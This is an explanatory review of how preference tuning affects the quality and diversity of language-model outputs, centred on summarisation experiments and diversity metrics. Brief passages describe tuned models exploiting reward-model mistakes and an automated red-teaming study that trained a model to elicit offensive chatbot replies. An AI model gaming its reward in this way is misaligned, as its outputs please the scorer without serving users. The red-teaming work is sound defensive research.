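# Quality and diversity in preference-tuned language models: the evidence from summarisation

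## How preference tuning works and how diversity is measured

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People, or sometimes another model, compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one, and developers then adjust the model to produce more outputs like the preferred ones. Nearly every widely used chatbot has gone through some version of this. Raters usually like the tuned model's outputs better, but those outputs also tend to be more alike. Sixteen summaries of the same text from a tuned model will often differ less from one another than sixteen from the same model before tuning.

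The best-known controlled evidence comes from summarisation. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained models in several ways on the same Reddit posts, measured quality and variety, and found a tradeoff between the two across methods. They left open whether that tradeoff is fundamental or a defect of current methods. Much of the later argument depends on what it means for outputs to be "more alike", so the measures matter here as much as the training.

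### A model as a distribution over summaries

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a post $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The product of these probabilities along a whole summary $y$ is the probability that the model writes exactly that summary:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

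The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible summaries of the post, and generates a summary by sampling from it. Diversity loss means that, after tuning, more of the probability is on fewer summaries, or on summaries that resemble one another.

Users can also sharpen or flatten the distribution at every token by changing the temperature, written $\tau$. The software divides the model's raw scores by $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, these become 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. Users can also cut off unlikely tokens with top-k sampling, which keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up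 to at least $p$.

A higher temperature makes a model's outputs more varied but somewhat worse. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give an example in which a model had to finish a story about a fire next door. At temperature 0.25, four of its five endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings varied much more, but one was the ungrammatical "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

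A diversity score is hard to interpret without the sampling settings. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 for their diversity measurements, while Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Differences between models within either paper are informative, but the raw scores can't be compared across the two papers.

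### From pretraining to preference tuning

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can summarise to some degree, but when given a post to summarise, it may instead continue the text with a reply or a second post.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect texts with human-written summaries and train the model to raise the probability of each summary. The loss is high when the model gives a very low probability to one of these summaries, so SFT pushes the model to cover the variety in the examples, including weak summaries.

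Next comes the reward model. Annotators see two summaries of one post and choose the better. A copy of the language model, modified to output a single number, learns a score $r(x, y)$ that predicts these choices. The usual assumption is that the chance of an annotator choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference in scores, passed through the logistic function $\sigma$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1:

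$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model then generates summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (PPO, in the experiment of Kirk and colleagues) shifts probability towards those that score well. Left to itself this process would pile all the probability onto whatever the reward model scores highest, including text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model it started as. The objective is to maximise

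$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over posts $x$. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over summaries drawn from the tuned model, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows when the tuned model often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price: a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it chase reward.

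Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the known exact solution of this objective and does without a separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of a chosen summary $y_w$ and a rejected summary $y_l$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

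The loss falls as the model raises the chosen summary, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected one.

In best-of-N, the SFT model writes N summaries, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The SFT model's weights don't change. The method takes N times as much computation per summary, which limits its practical use, but it is useful in experiments because it uses the same reward model as RLHF without the reinforcement learning. If RLHF reduces diversity and best-of-N doesn't, the reward model alone can't explain the loss.

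### Why summarisation became the test bed

Two datasets, TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail, recur in this research. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") consists of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) filtered it to about 120,000 posts, hired annotators to compare pairs of summaries, and released about 64,000 of these comparisons. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with the highlights published with them. Researchers often train a model on TL;DR and then test it on CNN/DailyMail to see whether it has learned to summarise more than Reddit posts.

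Summarisation is popular partly because its preference data are public, so anyone can train a comparable reward model. The task also suits the study of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues point out that summaries have a bounded length, which matters because most diversity measures are sensitive to length, and that a text has many valid summaries, so there is variety that tuning could reduce.

Tevet and Berant left summarisation out of their study of diversity measures because they considered diversity not necessarily desirable there. Someone who wants a summary usually wants one good one. Summarisation is therefore a poor task for judging how much a change in the output distribution matters, although it is convenient for detecting the change.

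### Measuring quality: win rates and LLM judges

The standard measure of quality is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the model's summary over a rival summary or a human-written reference. Human judges are slow and expensive, so most recent papers use a strong language model as the judge.

Kirk and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, in two ways. First, they had it label pairs that humans had already compared. It agreed with the human choice on 71.7% of TL;DR pairs and 65.5% of CNN/DailyMail pairs, about as often as human annotators agree with one another (roughly 70% and 66%). The second check was smaller, with 25 inputs from each dataset and two human labellers per output. Agreement on individual outputs ranged from 69% to 74%, but the overall win rates sometimes differed. On news articles, GPT-4 gave the RLHF model a win rate of 24% and the SFT model 8%,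 while the human labellers gave both 30%. With only 25 articles, this difference could be mostly noise. Still, gaps between methods measured by an LLM judge deserve some caution, especially on inputs unlike the training data.

LLM judges also have biases. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) asked GPT-4o to pick the more diverse of two sets of sentences. It picked the second set 87% of the time, even after they shuffled the order, so they had to make it score each set separately.

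Win rates cannot show a loss of diversity, whoever the judge is, because a judge who sees one summary at a time cannot tell whether the model would have written the same thing on every other attempt. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) made this point in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, before preference tuning was common. On summarisation and chitchat, they found diversity defects that human evaluation missed. Diversity therefore has to be measured separately, across whole sets of outputs.

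### Four measures of diversity

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures varied wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The older measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the total number. It penalises long texts, because the longer a text runs, the more often it must reuse words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, therefore changed the denominator to the number of different tokens one would expect from $C$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$:

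$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens observed. Later papers apply the same formula to n-grams and average over $n = 1$ to 5. The correction does less than its name suggests for small sets. With the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues used, sixteen summaries of 40 tokens each have $C = 640$ and a denominator of about 633, so EAD is nearly the same as the old measure. Only with thousands of tokens does the adjustment become large.

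Embedding diversity measures varied meaning. A sentence encoder such as Sentence-BERT turns each output into a vector $e_i$, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $K$ outputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

NLI diversity is based on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, run an NLI classifier on every ordered pair of outputs in a set and sum the scores, counting +1 for a contradiction, 0 for neutral and −1 for an entailment. A variant weights each score by the classifier's confidence. Karouzos and colleagues rescale the measure so that 0 means mutual entailment, 1 means neutrality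 and anything above 1 means net contradiction. The measure was designed for dialogue, where "yes" and "no" can both be good replies. It fits summarisation less well because two accurate summaries of one post should not contradict each other, so a high score may mean that one of them is wrong.

The Vendi Score converts similarities into an effective number of different outputs. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, put all pairwise similarities into a $K \times K$ matrix, divide it by $K$, and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

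$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi Score is 1 if all $K$ outputs are identical and $K$ if no two are at all similar. It separates samples with many clusters more clearly than average dissimilarity does. Suppose a large sample consists of equal-sized groups of identical outputs, with no similarity between groups. As the number of groups rises from two to four to eight, average dissimilarity rises from about 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88, while the Vendi Score doubles each time. When both measures use the same embeddings, their agreement is not independent confirmation of a result.

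A small example shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose a Reddit user writes at length about a roommate who has stopped paying rent, and a model produces three summaries:

- A: "My roommate stopped paying rent, so I am moving out."
- B: "I will leave because my flatmate no longer pays rent."
- C: "The person sharing my flat has quit paying, which is why I have decided to go."

The summaries differ in wording but not in content. For comparison, a fourth summary, D, gets the post wrong: "I will stay and cover my roommate's share of the rent." The EAD figures below are based on whole words. The embedding and Vendi figures assume a cosine similarity of 0.85 between any two paraphrases and 0.6 between D and any paraphrase. The NLI figures assume a classifier that makes no mistakes.

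| Measure | A three times | A, B and C | A, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Embedding diversity | 0 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| NLI diversity (sum) | −6 | −6 | +2 |
| Vendi Score | 1 | 1.48 | 1.87 |

EAD is close to its maximum for the paraphrases, and it drops slightly when D adds a different claim, because D happens to reuse a few words. NLI diversity gives the paraphrases the same score as three copies. The two embedding-based measures fall in between.

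Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real outputs. They compared two sets of sentences about a couple walking a dog in a park, one with different situations and one with near-paraphrases. The paraphrases scored higher for diversity on a word-overlap measure (0.59 against 0.49) but much lower on an embedding-based Vendi Score (1.9 against 2.7).

### Per-input and across-input diversity

Any of these measures, call it $D$, takes a set of outputs and returns a number. There are two natural ways to choose the set. Draw $K$ outputs $O_i = \{y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,K}\}$ for each of $N$ posts. Then, in the definitions of Kirk and colleagues,

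$$\mathrm{PerInput}_D(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i) \qquad \mathrm{AcrossInput}_D(\pi) = D\big(\{y_{1,1}, y_{2,1}, \dots, y_{N,1}\}\big)$$

Per-input diversity measures how much repeated summaries of the same post differ. Across-input diversity measures how much summaries of different posts differ, using one summary per post. A model that always returns the same summary of a given post has no per-input diversity, but it can still score well on across-input diversity because the posts are about different things. Across-input diversity falls when the model writes every summary in the same style and phrases, whatever the post. Users who request only one summary of each text would notice only a lack of across-input diversity.

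### How well the measures match human judgement

Tevet and Berant built the test that most later work relies on. They produced sets of responses whose diversity was known in advance and checked whether a measure ranked them correctly. In one version, a model generated the sets at different temperatures. In the other, crowdworkers wrote five responses with content as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. This gave sets with high and low content diversity, both with varied wording. The tasks were story endings, replies to Reddit comments and completions of three-word prompts. Other crowdworkers rated the sets to provide a human benchmark.

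Stasaski and Hearst later measured NLI diversity on the Reddit replies, which allows a direct comparison on that task. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

| Measure | With temperature | With content diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Embedding diversity (Sentence-BERT) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI diversity | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| NLI diversity, confidence-weighted | 0.44 | 0.62 |
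| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

N-gram counts track temperature very well but track diversity of content badly, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes a model's phrasing rather than its content. Embedding diversity looks close to human level in this table, but the table covers replies, the task where human ratings did worst. Human ratings scored 0.85 on story endings and 0.78 on prompt completions, compared with 0.77 and 0.68 for embedding diversity.

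Kirk and colleagues cite Tevet and Berant as having validated all three of the measures they used. That 2020 study tested Sentence-BERT similarity and plain distinct-n, but it could not have tested EAD or NLI diversity, which both date from 2022. The evidence for EAD comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a small sample of ten dialogue systems. EAD's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on another, compared with 0.42 and 0.62 for distinct-n.

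Newer studies mostly confirm that diversity measures based on meaning work better than those based on wording. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve measures on everyday sentences, using GPT-4o's ratings as the standard after checking them against linguistically trained annotators (80.6% agreement). Average embedding similarity matched those ratings on 72% to 80% of pairs, depending on the model that wrote the sentences, and the best Vendi variants matched on 73% to 81%. Self-BLEU, a popular measure of word overlap, matched on about 50%, no better than chance. Results also depend heavily on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports correlations between embedding diversity and human labels that range from 0.43 to 0.82 across kinds of task.

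The strongest criticism of embedding diversity comes from *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026), which compared 21 embedding-based measures and advises against using average pairwise distance at all. On real text, that measure's correlation with the true diversity ordering was about half what it was on simulated data, and the Vendi Score and a graph-based measure did better. However, the test sets were collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences spanning dozens of topics, and a different encoder partly fixed the weakness. The finding applies more to diversity across inputs than to diversity among sixteen summaries of a single post, which contain few clusters for an average to obscure.

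Few studies have validated these measures on summaries. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) comes closest. It compares an LLM judge's diversity scores with human raters' scores on 18 prompts, three of them for summarisation. The judge and the raters both found the diversity-trained model more diverse overall. The paper calls their scores highly correlated, but the 18 pairs of scores it lists have a correlation of only about 0.4.

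Poor quality also distorts measurements of diversity, tending to lower human ratings and raise automatic scores. Tevet and Berant found in pilot tests that people gave low diversity ratings to sets of poor quality, and had to instruct their raters to ignore quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same bias affected its human ratings of stories. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled the words of good sentences or asked for nonsense, most automatic diversity scores went up. Because preference tuning removes bad outputs, as intended, some of any measured fall in diversity may come from that removal alone.

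## Findings that preference tuning improves outputs and makes them more alike

Outside summarisation, the evidence that tuning makes outputs better and more alike comes from studies of stories, survey answers, random numbers, games and code. Few of these studies measured quality and diversity on the same outputs. Most measured only diversity and assumed that quality had improved, because tuned models do so well on benchmarks and in human ratings. That assumption is reasonable, but it leaves open how much diversity a model lost for a given gain in quality.

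### Reward and repetition before chatbots

Training models to earn more reward was already making their outputs less varied before preference tuning became common. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, to write text with a required property. Across 17 experiments, the text had to contain a single word such as "Paris", contain any word from a topical list, or be classified as, for example, very positive. The reward was 1 if the text had the property and 0 if it didn't. The experiments didn't use human preferences, but one of the methods they compared was PPO with a KL penalty, which later became standard in RLHF.

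One study tracked reward and diversity for the same models. In its "very positive" experiment, reinforcement learning without a penalty produced strings like "High quality performance high quality performance product". PPO with the penalty produced proper sentences, but very few distinct ones. In 10,000 samples, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times and another appeared 3,560 times, together making up about 80% of the output.

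The reward did not favour these two sentences over other positive ones. With a reward of 0 or 1, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the probability of every qualifying text by the same factor, so their relative probabilities would stay as they were in GPT-2. The concentration of outputs on these two sentences must therefore have come from imperfect training. Khalifa and colleagues' own method trains the model directly towards GPT-2's distribution restricted to qualifying texts. It had the best diversity scores overall and slightly less reward than PPO, and some of its outputs still lacked the required property when training stopped.

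Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, also measured quality and diversity on the same outputs. To find questions that lead a chatbot to give offensive replies, they had Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, write the questions, and used a classifier's rating of the replies as the reward. Before any tuning, 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning with the weakest of three KL penalties raised this to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those of paid human writers. Success at provoking offensive replies is an unusual measure of quality, but the experiment shows how adjusting the KL penalty can trade quality for diversity.

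### The forum post on mode collapse and its correction

The term "mode collapse" became popular for language models after November 2022, when a researcher writing as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer to "are bugs real?" every time, often assigning individual tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it became usefully varied. When janus edited an answer partway through, the model often returned to nearly the same ending, in one case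 word for word.

The post originally blamed RLHF in its title and text. janus later heard from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction at the top. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Human ratings therefore still determined which outputs it learned to imitate, but its behaviour is not evidence about reinforcement learning. The post does include a second-hand account of a model that OpenAI had trained with too much reinforcement learning, rewarding it for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's story ended up at a wedding party.

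A reply from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found no preference for 97. Over four prompts, the base model was not consistently more random than the tuned ones. One commenter objected that the test covered only the next token. A model may have many ways to word each sentence and still end every story with a wedding, and the commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more monotonous than those of text-davinci-002. Both sides relied on little more than a handful of prompts.

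O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, investigated this disagreement with a controlled experiment. They trained a series of models and, after each step, separately measured the diversity of next-token predictions and of finished outputs. SFT and reward-based tuning had different effects on the two. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found more collapse in later versions. Successive commercial models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. Both studies measured only diversity.

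### Simulated people

A high temperature can scatter a model's answers without making them reflect different points of view. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, designed a test that separates the two. They used each model to simulate a population, either by raising the temperature or by putting different text before the question, such as a short description of a person. Each simulated person named the colour they associated with a word, twice, for 199 words. The score for a word $w$ is

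$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $S$ is the set of simulated people, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$ is the perceptual distance between one person's two colours, and $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$ is the average distance between different people's colours. Suppose that each person's two colours for "optimism" are 10 units apart, while different people's colours are 30 units apart. The score is then about 14. If both distances are 30, the score is zero, however varied the answers look, because people differ from one another no more than they differ from themselves. Real people score 15.82.

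The study compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, with one model in each pair preference-tuned and the other not. In four pairs, the model without preference tuning had already learned to follow instructions, so the difference mostly reflects preference tuning rather than SFT. Preference tuning lowered the colour score by about 0.5. This drop is statistically clear but small next to the human score, which no model came near, so preference tuning can't explain most of the gap between these models and people.

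The second task was to judge which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one version of a concept. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. For language models, preference tuning lowered it by 0.08 on average.

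These results call for caution because the Gemma pair often went against the trend, and some models gave so many invalid answers that only three complete pairs remained for colours and four for concepts. The study also didn't measure quality, so it can't show what the tuned models gained.

### Games, random numbers and poems

Unpredictability helps in some tasks. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama-3.1 base model with four tuned versions: Meta's Llama-Instruct and models from three stages of the public Tulu recipe (SFT, then DPO, then the full recipe with reinforcement learning). Each model played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game with seven hiding places against a program that could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds each model won minus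 the percentage it lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

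The base model ranked first in every column. The tuned models became most predictable after a win or a tie, a pattern also common in people.

Results for random numbers were slightly more mixed. When West and Potts asked for one integer from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, and their outputs were roughly ten or more times further from uniform than the base models'. When they asked for ten integers in a row, three of the four tuned 70B models came closer to uniform frequencies than the base model did, but only because they avoided repeats. Truly random sequences of ten most often contain three repeats. The base models' sequences did too, but the tuned models' most often contained none.

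Quality and diversity are hard to separate in these tests, because playing predictably means playing badly. The poetry test is closer to ordinary writing. In a small contest with human judges, the base models wrote the most original poems in every comparison, and the tuned models seemed to trade originality for pleasantness. The judges assessed both qualities in the same kind of output, although the originality of one poem is not the same as variety across many. Results like these motivated later attempts to have a base model and a tuned model write together.

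On reasoning problems, the effect of lost diversity can be measured in correct answers. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* uses Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest has a Pass@1 and a Pass@10 of 50%. A model with a 40% chance on every attempt at every problem has a lower Pass@1, but its Pass@10 is above 99%. The paper reports that SFT on reasoning tasks raised Pass@1 while Pass@k fell quickly, and that later reinforcement learning did not restore Pass@k. Accuracy and diversity are measured on the same answers here, but the training did not use preferences.

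Different models can also produce similar outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) examined how similar responses to open-ended questions were, both within one model and between models. Similarity between models matters to someone who asks several chatbots for ideas and hopes to get different ones from each. It is weaker evidence about preference tuning, because developers also pretrain their models on overlapping text.

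### Which stage of tuning matters

The Tulu results suggest that SFT and preference tuning both contribute to the loss, at least for this recipe. In the hiding game, the models lost more during SFT than during DPO (52 points against 32 at 8B, and 45 against 36 at 70B). In rock-paper-scissors, they lost about twice as much or more during DPO as during SFT.

In story writing, the loss of diversity can be traced more clearly to the preference stage. *Mind the Gap* (2025) followed two generations of OLMo, a family of open models with published intermediate versions, and found that DPO reduced the diversity of stories more than any other stage. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reported a preregistered test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, in which diversity fell at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. The test drew ten responses to each of 300 prompts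 and measured how surprising each further response was, given the earlier ones. Karouzos and colleagues found that, in Olmo 3, the stage with the largest loss depended on the training data. The first two results concern diversity alone.

### Models that are too diverse

A model can lose diversity and still have enough. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared four small instruction-tuned models (two from Google's Gemma family and two Qwen models from Alibaba) with people. For both models and people, they estimated the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, then divided the model's figure by the human one. A model is too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too diverse if it is below 1. For example, if people split 60–40 on a question, two of them agree 52% of the time. A model that splits 95–5 gives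 matching answers 90.5% of the time, so the ratio is 1.74.

The models first answered three large opinion surveys on behalf of specified demographic groups. Three of the four models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model was close to the human level. The models then wrote programs, which were scored for structural similarity. Compared with human programmers, both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too diverse, with medians from 0.74 to 1.64.

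This is good evidence against the idea that every tuned model is less varied than people, but weaker evidence about what tuning does. The study compared tuned models with people, not with their own pretrained versions, so a Qwen model may have lost a lot of variety in tuning and still have more than human programmers. Also, the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Wrong programs can differ in more ways than right ones, so part of the models' extra diversity may be error, and the main comparison has no quality measure that could rule this out.

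Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models further on human answers. Beyond about 3,000 survey examples, every model had a median ratio within 10% of the human level on every survey, and with enough training the programming ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. Small amounts of data could make things worse, though: the smaller Qwen model first rose to 2.22 on one survey. They also proved a limit on how far apart the two matching probabilities can be:

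$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Here $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ is the model's, and $C$ is the probability that two independent answers match. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the matching probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. A model that closely fits a varied population must therefore be about as varied itself. Preference tuning instead aims to make preferred outputs more likely, whether or not people would produce them that often.

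### Losing the ability to change sides

The loss of diversity would matter much less if a tuned model gave one kind of answer by default but could still give others on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday dilemmas that have two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models towards one end, then used unseen questions to measure which answer each model gave by default and whether it could answer from either side when explicitly instructed to. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

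Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all unseen questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. When they failed to do so on multiple-choice questions, they gave the trained answer whichever side the instruction named. A weaker KL penalty made this decline worse in both RLHF and DPO. The ability lasted longer in free-form answers, where some models could still argue for the opposing option after they had stopped picking it, but it eventually declined there too.

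Most of the failures were not refusals. When Dierking and colleagues asked which of the two answers matched a described point of view, the models usually failed on the same questions. In Llama-3.1, a little training on this recognition task restored both recognition and instruction-following from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its default. The recognition and instruction prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

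Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on a one-sided signal, which is harsher than the mixed training of commercial models, and they tracked defaults and steerability rather than quality. They also tried a remedy that penalises the model when the mix of viewpoints across its answers strays from the developer's chosen mix. In theory, the penalty changes only how often each viewpoint appears, while the reward still determines which answers are favoured within a viewpoint. In two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they rewarded one side of one dimension while the penalty moved the answers on another dimension closer to the chosen mix.

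## The summarisation experiment of Kirk and colleagues

Kirk and colleagues measured output quality and diversity for models that differed only in their tuning. Their main base model was LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. It is small and weak by today's standards, so the numbers below apply to models of that generation.

### How they trained and tested the models

Kirk and colleagues trained the SFT model on 116,722 Reddit posts with their summaries, using each pair once. They trained the reward model, another copy of LLaMA, on the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. On comparisons not used in training, its preference matched the human choice 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles.

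For RLHF, Kirk and colleagues set the KL penalty to β = 0.05, a value taken from Stiennon and colleagues. Early trials suggested that it balanced performance against over-optimising the reward model. PPO ran for up to 750 steps, with 256 summaries per step. For best-of-16, the SFT model generated the candidates at temperature 0.7.

To save computation, Kirk and colleagues froze the first 80% of the layers and tuned only the rest. They tested the effect of freezing on three small models from OPT, an older Meta family. Freezing lowered the accuracy of the reward models by one to two percentage points and made little difference to how closely SFT summaries matched the human ones. They did not test how freezing affected RLHF or diversity, so its effect on the main result is unknown.

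Kirk and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each model's summary with the human-written one, first on unseen Reddit posts and then on CNN/DailyMail news articles, which none of the models had trained on. The generalisation gap is the drop in win rate from Reddit to news. They measured diversity by sampling 16 summaries from each model for each of 500 inputs at temperature 1.

### Quality on Reddit posts and news articles

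Best-of-16 beat RLHF, and RLHF beat SFT, on both datasets. The paper plots the LLaMA results without a table of values, so the figures here are approximate. On Reddit posts, the RLHF model won between 40% and 50% of comparisons with the human-written summary, and best-of-16 won more than that but less than 60%. SFT had the lowest win rate, between 10% and 20%, on news articles.

All three methods did worse on news, by about 20 to 25 points. SFT and best-of-16 dropped by the same amount, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to the reward model's accuracy holding up well on news. If the reward model had also become worse at choosing, best-of-16 should have dropped more than SFT, because both its candidates and its selection would have been weaker. They conclude that the whole drop for best-of-16 came from the SFT model that wrote the candidates.

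Best-of-16 used the same reward model as RLHF and produced better summaries without changing the SFT model's weights. This counts against the idea that RLHF loses diversity because higher quality requires it. Kirk and colleagues still consider RLHF more practical because of the computation best-of-16 requires.

There is little evidence that people would share GPT-4's preference for RLHF over SFT. In the small human check, the labellers rated the two models equally on news articles, where GPT-4 had favoured RLHF. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 gave both models 40%, while the labellers gave RLHF 48% and SFT 40%. GPT-4 and the labellers therefore never both preferred RLHF on the same dataset, though a check this small could easily have missed a real difference. The case that RLHF improves quality thus depends on GPT-4's judgements over the larger test sets.

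### Diversity of the summaries

RLHF sharply reduced variety among summaries of the same post. Per-input EAD was approximately 0.8 for the SFT model and 0.4 for the RLHF model. Sixteen SFT summaries of a post therefore contained about as many different n-grams as thirteen summaries that shared none, while sixteen RLHF summaries contained about as many as six. Embedding diversity also fell, from between 0.4 and 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.3, so the summaries became more alike in meaning as well as wording.

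NLI diversity did not fall. Both models scored about 0.90, differing by around 0.003. Kirk and colleagues took this to mean that the models are similarly diverse "in a logical sense". A simpler explanation is that the measure suits summaries poorly and had little to detect. To suit the NLI classifier, they also gave it single sentences sampled from the summaries, and two sentences about different parts of a post will usually be neutral towards each other.

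Across inputs, the differences were much smaller. SFT was slightly more diverse than RLHF, but all three methods scored within about 0.02 to 0.04 of one another on both EAD and embedding diversity. SFT's across-input EAD could not be much higher than its per-input EAD, because the per-input score, measured on sixteen summaries of a single post, was already close to the maximum.

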